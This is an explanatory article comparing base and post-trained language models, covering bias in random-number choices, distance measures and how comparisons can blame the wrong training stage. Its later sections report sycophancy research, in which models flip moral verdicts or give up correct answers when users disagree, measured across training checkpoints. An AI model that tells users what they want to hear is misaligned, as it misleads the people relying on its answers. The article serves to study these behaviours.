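# Comparing base and post-trained language models to find where distributional distortions come from

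## Base models, post-trained models and what counts as a distortion

A large language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for text. Developers make a chat assistant in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further until it follows instructions and answers questions as an assistant would. Some developers publish both versions, so anyone who finds an assistant's answers repetitive, overconfident or politically lopsided can put the same questions to the base model and see whether the fault was there before post-training.

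Researchers have compared base and post-trained models to trace several distortions to a stage of training, and to ask whether a base model has anything like a character of its own. The comparison only works if it is clear what the outputs should have looked like, and people can mean different things when they call a model "skewed".

### From token probabilities to answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. To generate text, a program draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is a product. For three tokens:

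P(x1 x2 x3) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1 x2)

where the bar means "given the text so far". The same product yields the probability of an answer, with some bookkeeping. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, adds up the probabilities of an answer's usual spellings (with and without a leading space, for instance, since most models treat these as different tokens) and multiplies each by the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping factor, the answer "1" would also collect the probability of "17", which begins with it. The last step is to divide by the total for all valid answers.

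Suppose a base model is given a survey question and these sums come to 0.31 for "Yes", 0.175 for "No" and 0.015 for "No opinion". The remaining half of the probability is on text that does not answer the question, such as another survey question. Dividing each sum by their total, 0.50, gives 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03, which is the model's answer distribution for that prompt. Sampling many answers and counting them would estimate the same distribution, but less precisely.

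### What pretraining and post-training each reward

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. If the same context appears many times with different continuations, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of those continuations, and it is higher if the model puts all its probability on the most common one.

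Post-training starts from a checkpoint, a saved state of the network, and changes which outputs score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how much difference this makes with a pair of completions. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues a half-sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then adds the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. Four methods account for most post-training.

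Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on different text. The model learns to imitate responses that developers have chosen, so its target is still a distribution of text, but much narrower than that of web text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) drops imitation. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then generates responses of its own, and training shifts probability towards those with high scores. The usual objective is to maximise

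average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting checkpoint)

where KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions (defined below), and a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The reward applies to each response as a whole. No part of it depends on how often people give one answer or another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each pair it computes how much the probability of each response has grown relative to the starting checkpoint, and the loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead:

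loss = −log σ( β log[ P(preferred) / P₀(preferred) ] − β log[ P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ] )

Here P₀ is the starting checkpoint and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In practice, as Lambert notes, the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and it is not well understood where the lost probability goes.

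Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is similar to RLHF but uses a checking program instead of a reward model. A correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. Many developers leave out the KL penalty here, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

An assistant has usually been through several of these stages, sometimes more than once, and pretraining itself may end with a phase on selected data (mid-training), so the line between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. The starting checkpoint also limits what the later stages can do. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models only for producing one film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B,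 which had not produced it once in 10,000 samples, never learned to. A graded reward for near misses raised a smaller model's rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, so the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning in general. Under rewards like those of RLVR, training mostly moves probability among behaviors the base model already has.

### Four reference distributions

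In what follows, a distortion is a systematic gap between a model's output distribution and a stated reference distribution. The literature uses four references.

The uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, is the right standard when nothing favours any answer, as with a request for a random number. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a post-trained model that was supposed to pick uniformly between 1 and 100 returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. For a coin flip, it returned heads 85% of the time.

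Another reference is how often each continuation follows a given context in the training corpus. The cross-entropy loss pulls a base model towards this distribution. The distribution is hard to observe because most prompts never occur word for word in the corpus.

When researchers use a model to stand in for survey respondents, the natural reference is the share of a human population who would give each answer. Researchers have to name the population, because adults in Texas and adults in Norway will not answer in the same proportions.

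For questions with a right answer, the reference is how often the model's answers are correct. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match that frequency, so if it assigns 70% probability to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right.

No model can match all four at once. For example, if most web pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, a base model that matches its corpus will make that mistake too.

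### A worked example

Suppose a pollster has asked every adult in a town an invented survey question, "Should the town ban cars from its centre?", with three possible answers, and someone has counted what follows that question in the training corpus.

| | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Training corpus | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Base model | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
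| Post-trained model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The corpus differs from the town for a mundane reason: people without an opinion on traffic rarely write about traffic.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where the sum runs over the answers a. It goes from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Between the base model and the corpus it is ½(0.02 + 0 + 0.02) = 0.02. Between the base model and the townspeople it is ½(0.22 + 0.05 + 0.27) = 0.27. So the same model, with the same outputs, is almost perfectly faithful to its corpus and badly distorted relative to people. Whether it "has a distortion" is not a question with an answer until someone names the reference.

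The corpus is 0.25 from the town, which accounts for nearly all of the base model's 0.27. The post-trained model is 0.50 from the town, so post-training increased the distance by 0.23. The two models are 0.28 apart, which is more than 0.23 because part of the movement was an improvement. "No" fell from 0.35 to 0.08, and the first part of that drop brought it closer to the town's 0.30. The distance between two checkpoints therefore need not equal the change in their distance from a reference.

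Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

With natural logarithms, three equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three. The entropy is 1.09 for the townspeople's answers, 0.82 for the corpus, 0.77 for the base model and 0.38 for the post-trained model. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely answers, which is easier to picture. This number is 2.97 for the town, 2.16 for the base model and 1.46 for the post-trained model. Ansari reports the shortfall from the maximum entropy, which is 0.33 for the base model and 0.72 for the post-trained model. Entropy does not show which answers hold the probability, so a model that swapped the corpus's figures for "Yes" and "No" would have the same entropy as the corpus but be wrong about the majority.

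The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by the ratios of their probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The KL divergence is about 0.006 with the corpus as P and the base model as Q. With the townspeople as P, it is 0.47. "No opinion" contributes 0.69 because the town gives that answer ten times the probability that the base model does, and the other two answers together contribute −0.22. KL divergence is large when a model gives almost no probability to something that happens often, and infinite when the model gives it none. It also depends on the order of its arguments. It is 0.21 from the post-trained model to the base model, which is the order the RLHF penalty uses, and 0.30 in the other direction.

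The average cross-entropy loss in pretraining equals the corpus's entropy plus the KL divergence from corpus to model. The base model's loss on this question is therefore 0.82 + 0.006, or about 0.83. A model that reproduced the townspeople's answers perfectly would have a higher loss, 1.03, so pretraining would push it away from those answers.

### The pure-predictor account, and three explanations of a distortion

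On the pure-predictor account, a base model only estimates what text comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models this way, as predictive models of their training corpus. Much of that corpus records people who argue, plan and want things, and predicting their words well requires some model of their beliefs and aims. A persona is a character that a model can portray, with traits that persist across a text. On the pure-predictor account, any opinions or goals in the output belong to the persona. The paper compares the network to a simulation engine, which has no stake in the aims of the people it simulates. It contrasts this with a picture popular online, in which the network is an alien creature with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask.

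On this account, the 0.62 in the town example is a forecast about documents, not anyone's opinion. It means that about 62 of every hundred texts containing this question would continue with "Yes". The forecast should change if the question comes at the end of an angry letter from a shopkeeper who relies on passing cars, because such letters continue differently in the corpus.

When a base model nevertheless departs from some reference, there are three candidate explanations.

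Approximation error is the gap between a base model and its training text that arises because the model fits that text imperfectly. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured this error in an artificial language. They trained one network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They then trained new models on a million sentences generated by that network. This let them compute the exact error for any further sentence, as the log of the new model's probability minus the log of the true one. The new models gave genuine sentences too little probability, especially rare ones, and gave deliberately garbled sentences too much. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. The models were small by present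 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models, but the definition does. In the town example, the base model's error on "No opinion" is log(0.03/0.05), or −0.51.

Inherited skew is a departure from people or truth that the base model reproduces from its training text. The distance of 0.25 between the corpus and the town is an example. Fitting the corpus better would not remove it, since a base model with no approximation error would still be 0.25 from the townspeople.

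From here on, "character" means a stable disposition of the model itself that its training text, fitting error and the prompt don't explain. A base model that continues the shopkeeper's letter with a shopkeeper's views is portraying a persona, which is not evidence of character. Evidence would be something like a lean towards banning cars that persisted whoever the prompt presented as the writer, even writers who lean the other way in the corpus. The lean would also have to be too large and too regular to result from a poor fit. Because the definition works by exclusion, anyone who attributes a character to a base model needs at least a rough estimate of what its corpus would have predicted.

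## How a paired comparison works, shown on the choice of a random number

In a paired comparison, researchers make the same measurement on a base model and on a post-trained model derived from it. They pick a reference distribution, obtain a distribution of answers from each model using prompts as similar as the two models allow, and measure how far each distribution is from the reference. Then they compare the two distances.

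The two models have to be parent and descendant, which was probably not the case in an early comparison. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42, while the post-trained model text-davinci-002 was strongly biased toward 97. Janus attributed the difference to RLHF, but later learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF and that davinci was probably not its parent. When *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated the test with a likelier parent, the base model did not consistently have the higher entropy. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, because their developers often publish both the base and post-trained checkpoints.

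### Five verdicts

A gap has a size. With some measures it also has a direction, because the model can put too much or too little probability on an answer. Comparing two gaps therefore has five possible outcomes.

| Verdict | Gap in the base model | Gap in the post-trained model | What one may say about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited unchanged | Present | Same direction, about the same size | It arose before post-training, which left it alone |
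| Amplified | Present | Same direction, larger | It arose before post-training, which accounts for the increase |
| Introduced | None beyond noise | Present | It first appeared in behaviour during post-training |
| Reduced | Present | Same direction, smaller or gone | It arose before post-training, which removed some or all of it |
| Reversed | Present | Opposite direction | Post-training accounts for the present direction |

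The invented town survey yields several of these verdicts at once. Relative to the townspeople, the base model put 0.22 too much probability on "Yes" and the post-trained model put 0.50 too much, so post-training amplified the gap. "No" went from 0.05 too high to 0.22 too low, a reversal. "No opinion" was 0.27 too low before post-training and 0.28 too low after, so the base model's gap barely changed. With the corpus as the reference, the excess on "Yes" was only 0.02 in the base model and 0.30 in the post-trained model, so the natural verdict is "introduced". Each verdict therefore applies only to one feature and one reference. Total variation distance does not record the direction of a gap, so it cannot show a reversal.

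A verdict also shows only when a gap arose, not why. If the gap was "inherited unchanged", the base model may fit its training text badly, copy a skew in that text, or have a character of its own. If it was "introduced", the post-training data need not have contained the habit, because post-training can bring out a tendency that the model acquired in pretraining but did not show. If several stages lie between the two checkpoints, comparing the pair alone cannot identify which stage caused the gap.

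### Computing the distribution instead of sampling it

Ansari's study of random integers is a good example because the reference distribution is uniform. Ansari asked models from 18 open-weight lines for a random integer from 1 to N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Most of the lines had both a base and a post-trained version.

Asking a hundred times and counting the answers, as earlier studies did, is too coarse for N = 100. Even a perfect random number generator would miss about 37 of the hundred integers in a hundred draws, since each has a chance of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of never coming up. On average, its counts would have a total variation distance of about 0.37 from uniform. Most of the base models in the study are closer to uniform than that, so sampling noise would hide their real deviations.

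Ansari instead computed each integer's probability, P(n), from the model's token probabilities. This meant adding up the probabilities of the integer's usual spellings, each multiplied by the stopping factor, which is the probability that the model stops after that spelling. A model counts as stopping if its next token is an end marker or a line break.

At N = 100, this takes at most 200 short runs of the model. The method leaves out unusual spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" in a model that has a single token for "17", and Ansari did not measure their total probability. In one check against 5,000 sampled answers from the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B, 15 was the most likely integer by both methods, with a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587.

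### Valid mass and prefilled answers

Ansari calls the sum of P(n) over all N integers the valid mass. It is the probability that the model writes a bare valid number and stops. Dividing each P(n) by the valid mass gives the answer distribution. If the valid mass is low, that distribution describes a small and possibly odd part of the model's behaviour. For instance, the base version of Mistral-7B would have been the most uniform model in the study at N = 30, with a distance of 0.061 from uniform, but its valid mass was 0.027, below the 0.10 that Ansari required.

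Dividing by the valid mass also hides the invalid answers that base models sometimes give. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can draw samples from known probability distributions. The base models gave more varied answers than their post-trained versions but sometimes produced values that the distribution does not allow.

Matching the prompts is harder because a base model treats a request as a document to continue, and the continuation may be anything. So Ansari gave base models two solved examples (an integer between 1 and 7, answered with 4, and one between 1 and 12, answered with 9), followed by the real request and "A:", which makes the next token very likely to be a number. A post-trained model that receives the request in its chat format can open with any words, and Qwen3-0.6B began with "Sure" 41% of the time. Comparing these two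 set-ups would mix the effect of post-training with the effect of making a model answer immediately.

The solution is to prefill the assistant's turn. The experimenter writes the opening words, here "Answer: ", and the model continues from there, so both checkpoints have to produce a number at the same point. Ansari also switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, because by default they write out some reasoning before they answer, which leaves almost no probability for a number at the start.

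Three of the 18 lines had no usable pair, which left 15. Phi-4-mini has no public base checkpoint, the post-trained Mistral-7B almost never stopped after its number, and the post-trained gemma-2-2b had too little valid mass.

### What changed in the 15 pairs

At N = 30, all 15 post-trained models were further from uniform than their base models. Google's gemma-3-4b moved the most, from a total variation distance of 0.135 to 0.966. The maximum for 30 integers is 0.967, and the post-trained model gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996. SmolLM2-1.7B moved the least, from 0.145 to 0.260. Some base models were nearly uniform, such as OLMo-2-7B, which had a distance of 0.063 and a valid mass of 0.995 before post-training and a distance of 0.520 after it. Others were already far from uniform, such as Qwen3-8B, which went from 0.475 to 0.924. The verdict on this measure is generally "amplified",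 though "introduced" would be almost as fair for OLMo-2-7B.

The distance does not show which integers lost probability, so Ansari divided the probability on a set of integers by the probability a uniform distribution would give that set. A ratio of 1.00 means no preference. For the endpoints, 1 and N, Ansari made the comparison with the average integer between them. The last row below compares odd with even integers, excluding the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's most probable integer. All figures are medians for N = 100, taken separately over the usable base models and the usable post-trained models, not over matched pairs.

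| Feature at N = 100 | Base | Post-trained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning 1 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 | Amplified |
| Returning 100 | 0.41 | below 0.0001 | Amplified |
| Multiples of 10, without 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | Introduced |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 | Introduced or reversed |
| Odd relative to even | 1.16 | 2.09 | Amplified |

Endpoint avoidance is the most reliable of these results because it holds at every range and does not depend on how the integers are grouped. Base models returned an endpoint 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as an interior integer. Post-trained models returned an endpoint less than a thousandth as often as an interior integer.

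Avoidance of multiples of 10 is the clearest distortion introduced by post-training. Base models gave these numbers 0.92 to 1.12 times their fair share, depending on the range, while post-trained models gave them at most 0.12 times. Most of the evidence comes from N = 100, because the range has only one multiple of 10 between its endpoints at N = 20 and two at N = 30.

The other multiples of 5 are harder to classify. At N = 30 they fell from 1.33 to 0.59, which looks like a reversal but is based on only three integers. At N = 100 the base models' lean of 1.10 is too slight to rely on.

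The odd-number result shows why it was necessary to remove each model's favourite. Without the controls, post-trained models seemed to prefer odd numbers by a factor of 7.32 at N = 5, but only because nearly all of them favoured 3. With the controls, the preference was consistent across models only at N = 100, where 27 of 33 post-trained results leaned towards odd numbers. (The 33 include most models twice, with and without prefill.)

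Post-training can affect the probability of a single integer differently in different models. The probability of 17 at N = 30 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In gemma-3-4b it rose from 0.92 to 30 times the uniform value. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 5.34 to 0.01 times the uniform value, reversing the base model's preference for 17. In Qwen3-0.6B it fell from 2.51 to 1.06 times, which is closer to uniform, even though the model's overall distribution became less uniform. Post-training concentrated the probability on fewer integers in every pair, but the base model's preferences did not predict which ones.

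All fifteen pairs showed the result, but it may not hold as widely for other models. Eight of the pairs are Qwen models, which share a developer and probably much of their training, so they are not independent tests. No model had more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and Ansari used only one English prompt. The prompt may also have affected the comparison, because only the base models saw solved examples. Both example answers lie inside their ranges rather than at the endpoints, which may have led the base models to avoid endpoints more than they otherwise would. In that case, post-training had a larger effect than the table indicates. On the other hand, the two example answers differ, which may have led the base models to vary their answers more and made them look more uniform than they are.

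### Is it the model or the decoder?

The decoder, the program that draws tokens from a model's probabilities, can distort those probabilities. Many decoders use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. Rare answers then disappear, and someone who sees only the samples might think the model never gave them any probability.

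Ansari separated the effect of the 95% cutoff from that of post-training by recomputing each distribution at N = 30 with the cutoff in place. The cutoff added a median of 0.035 to the distance from uniform, and never more than 0.082, while post-training had added between 0.115 and 0.831. The one large decoder effect came at a lower temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1. At 0.7, the cutoff left Qwen3-0.6B with 5 of the 30 integers on one computer and 11 on another. The counts differed because tiny rounding differences changed which tokens fell inside the cutoff.

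Abaskohi and colleagues also found that the failure was already present in the probabilities. The answers they sampled from the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B closely followed the distributions they computed for those models. A user also cannot undo the concentration by raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that the odds of OpenAI's GPT-4o producing its most likely choice over its second were sometimes more than a million to one. Turning such odds into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

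### The earlier sampled result

Researchers knew that base models are closer to uniform before anyone enumerated spellings. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, one from Meta and three from stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. They collected 1,500 integers from 0 to 10 from each model. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, while Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time. Post-training amplified this preference, since 7 was already the base models' most common answer. The pattern held at 70 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes that Ansari tested. It also held when they raised a post-trained model's temperature until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's, partly because the added randomness went into invalid outputs.

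The second experiment shows that the result can depend on the measure. When the models had to write ten numbers in a row, the frequencies became more even, and by this measure three of the four post-trained models at 70 billion parameters were now less distorted than the base model. But they achieved this by avoiding repeats, which made each draw depend on the earlier ones. Ten independent draws from eleven integers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, whereas the post-trained models' most often had none.

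Sampling also showed exceptions to the general trend. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer according to stated probabilities. For a 70/30 split, the post-trained model was closer to the target than the base model, with a total variation distance of 0.02 versus 0.15. For a five-way target with two equal peaks, the distances were 0.35 and 0.33, so close that sampling could hardly distinguish them. Averaged over five targets, though, the post-trained version was farther from the target in all three model families that the paper compared.

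West and Potts then tested the models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played against a program that could see its move probabilities and chose the best reply to its most likely move. A random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more games in every hundred than it won, and Meta's assistant lost 50 more. In a hiding game, where a random player would finish about 71 ahead, the base model finished 51 ahead and the assistant finished 38 behind.

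In the poetry experiment, people compared four-line poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two assistants. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant one on none. Raters' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and not with originality (−0.08). If the people whose choices train reward models have similar preferences, RLHF would push models towards pleasant and familiar verse. The experiment was small, with five poems per model on each topic. Poems also have no reference distribution, so the result concerns quality and isn't a distortion in the sense used here.

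### People also pick seven

A base model predicts text that people wrote, and people are also poor at picking random numbers. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus raised this point and tried prompts in which a speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still strongly favoured one number, usually the highest.

In the classic human study, *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (1976), Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. When the results were pooled with those of three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had said 7. In follow-up experiments described by the writer Ian Leslie, only 17% chose 7 from a range of 6 to 15, and about as few chose it from 0 to 9 when the experimenter casually added "like 7". Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem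 spontaneous. The ends of the range feel too obvious, and so may the midpoint, the even numbers and the multiples of 3, which leaves 7.

Leslie argues that language models learned this habit from human text and then exaggerated it. The checkpoints support this fairly well for the number 7. At N = 10, 7 was the most frequent answer in 11 of 16 base models and 28 of 33 post-trained results. The excess on 7 alone puts people at least 0.18 from uniform, close to the median base model's 0.19, although the ranges differ slightly and equal distances do not imply the same preferences. GPT-4o, by contrast, returned 7 in 97% of calls. The base models' partial avoidance of endpoints also fits the explanation that the habit came from human text, so it is weak evidence of character.

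The avoidance of round numbers is harder to explain. Base models did not avoid them, so the habit did not simply carry over from web text. Kubovy and Psotka do not mention it in people, but their experiments could hardly have found it, because the only multiple of 10 in their four ranges that was not an endpoint was 10 itself, in the range from 6 to 15. Ansari suggests that post-training data may contain human habits of number choice, but did not test this because, according to the paper, those data are not public for any of the models. However, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* describes the full OLMo-2 pipeline as released, so for that model, at least, someone could search the post-training data for requests for a random number and count how often the answer is round.

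## How a comparison can blame the wrong stage

The conclusions about random numbers depend on three assumptions: that the base checkpoint has seen nothing like post-training data, that the post-trained checkpoint went through the stages its name suggests, and that both models are doing the same task. When one of these assumptions fails, a comparison can produce a clear result that points to the wrong stage. Most of the cases below concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because researchers have traced it to pretraining, to SFT and to preference training.

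### Base models that have already seen assistant text

A base model can be trained on any kind of text, including text in an assistant's style. Developers usually keep their best data for mid-training, when they add more code and mathematics and often questions paired with assistant-style answers. Around the same time they anneal the model, meaning that they lower the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network. Assistant text also gets into the training data by accident, because people have posted chatbot transcripts and chatbot-written articles all over the web since late 2022. A model trained on those pages can imitate an assistant fairly well without any post-training.

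Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. Each trial begins with a short moral scenario, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, followed by a verdict that the researchers wrote as the assistant's reply. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and asks for the verdict again. Huang and Cai define capitulation as the probability that the verdict flips after disagreement minus the probability that it flips after the neutral remark.

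In OLMo-3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, just as instruction data entered the mix. The finished base model scored 0.54, and post-training changed that score by roughly 0.15 or less. Much of the capitulation seems to have come from data that resembles post-training data, but anyone who compared only the finished base model with its assistant would conclude that it came from pretraining, and might look for its source in ordinary web text. Instruction data in pretraining does not always raise capitulation, though. The pretraining mix of another open model, Apertus v1 8B, also contains instruction-style sources, but its capitulation stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

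The choice of starting checkpoint can reverse the conclusion about a training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how often models gave up a correct answer when the user argued against it. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, the rate was 65.9% in the base model, 24.5% after a mid-training stage and 53.4% after SFT. SFT appears to reduce sycophancy when compared with the base model, but it more than doubled the rate from the checkpoint immediately before it.

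The remedy is to add a third, earlier checkpoint. Arcee AI has released three checkpoints from a single training run of a model with about 400 billion parameters. Arcee saved the first, Trinity-Large-TrueBase, after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing or any instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base comes from the end of pretraining, at 17 trillion tokens, and Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained assistant. Nobody seems to have measured a distortion across all three, but their scores on exam-style benchmarks show what the middle checkpoint adds.

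| Benchmark | TrueBase | Base | Preview | Share of the gain before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 51.6 | 66.0 | 75.3 | 61% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 14% |

Without Base in the comparison, post-training would appear to produce the whole gain on both tests. The shares are rough because the test settings may differ between base models and assistants. A distortion could be divided between training stages in the same way. If it were absent from TrueBase and present in Base, late pretraining would be the place to look for its cause.

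Several training changes still separate Base from TrueBase, and any of them could explain a difference between the two. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes three data phases in the ratio 13:4:3, with more code and mathematics in the later ones. In a run of 17 trillion tokens, the first phase ends at about 11 trillion, so TrueBase comes from within that phase. Between the two checkpoints, the model trained on 7 trillion more tokens, the data mix changed twice, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak.

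TrueBase is not entirely free of assistant-like text either. The data plan includes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it web pages that a program had turned into questions and answers. The later phases changed the proportions of the mix but not its basic components, so TrueBase probably trained on a good deal of this material. "No instruction data" here excludes only data made for instruction training, not all question-and-answer text.

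### The wrong training method

In the best-known misattribution, described earlier, janus blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted on 8 November 2022, originally had "due to RLHF" at the end of its title. Eleven days later janus withdrew the attribution in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). In the original post, janus changed the title, added a correction and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever RLHF appeared.

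The information had been public but hard to find. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note on its website that the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the published RLHF method, but a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI later described this method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score.

Janus's account of the mistake is useful because the reasoning was reasonable. Reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy, so Janus took text-davinci-002's very low entropy as part of the evidence that it had been trained that way. Janus had also discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The observations about the model still held after the correction, and only the inference from them to a training method was wrong.

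Even with the label corrected, it was unclear which training method was responsible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, did not settle on 97 as its random number. This seems to implicate supervised fine-tuning, but text-davinci-002 was trained on highly rated outputs from a mix of earlier models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning could have reproduced their tendencies.

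The same complication affects current models. Yang and colleagues note that much of the SFT data in the recipes they studied comes from frontier models that have had preference training. A habit that first appears at the SFT stage of a small open model may therefore come from the preference training of a large closed one.

When a model's training recipe is published, researchers can check which checkpoints it was trained from. OLMo-3 has an Instruct version and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering. According to Huang and Cai, the Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than directly from the base model. A comparison of Instruct with the base model therefore includes the effect of training on reasoning data.

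### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, that base models were already sycophantic. Each prompt was written as a conversation in which a user gives a short biography that reveals a view, then asks whether the assistant agrees with a claim, such as that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. The prompt ends where the assistant has to choose between "Agree" and "Disagree". A model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about 50% of the time. Agreement with the user rose with model size. It was already strong before any RLHF, and RLHF changed it little.

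Anthropic's finding that larger base models tend to agree with the user puzzled the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023), who tested it in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. The prompt contains almost no information about the assistant, so a well-calibrated predictor should be unsure whether the assistant will agree with the user. In a quick first test on the questions about language research, the OpenAI base models davinci and code-davinci-002 matched the user's view 49% and 57% of the time. The post-trained text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched it 95% and 93% of the time. A more careful rerun put davinci at 53.7% and a newer base model, davinci-002, at 53.5%. In the comments, someone with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7% on 1,000 questions, so this larger model did not show the effect Anthropic found.

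Commenters proposed several explanations, and some could be tested:

- Perez asked whether the two sides had used different statistics. Anthropic had counted how often the sycophantic answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Computing Anthropic's statistic gave much the same result.
- The prompts differed slightly, since Anthropic's ended with words like "I believe the best answer is". Adding them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, which is far too little to close the gap.
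- Anthropic's "zero steps" model might not have been a pure base model. An earlier Anthropic paper had used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a set of polite assistant dialogues preceded every prompt. Perez replied that the sycophancy paper had used none before RLHF.

That leaves the training data as the most likely explanation. Perez and colleagues suggested that online discussions often take place between people with similar views, and a corpus with more such discussions could make a model more likely to predict agreement. Neither company has published its corpus, so outsiders can't check this. OpenAI's models may also have been the unusual ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google researchers found sycophancy in large PaLM base models too.

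These models are all old now. Yang and colleagues gave Perez's questions to newer base models, and the results fell between the two earlier groups. SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 8B matched the user's view 71% to 72% of the time. These figures are averages over politics, philosophy and language research, so they are not directly comparable with nostalgebraist's, but they suggest that current open base models lean moderately towards the user before post-training.

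Whether post-training then worsens the distortion depends on what the user does. Both recent studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B, which was post-trained from it, and together they reach three different conclusions about the pair.

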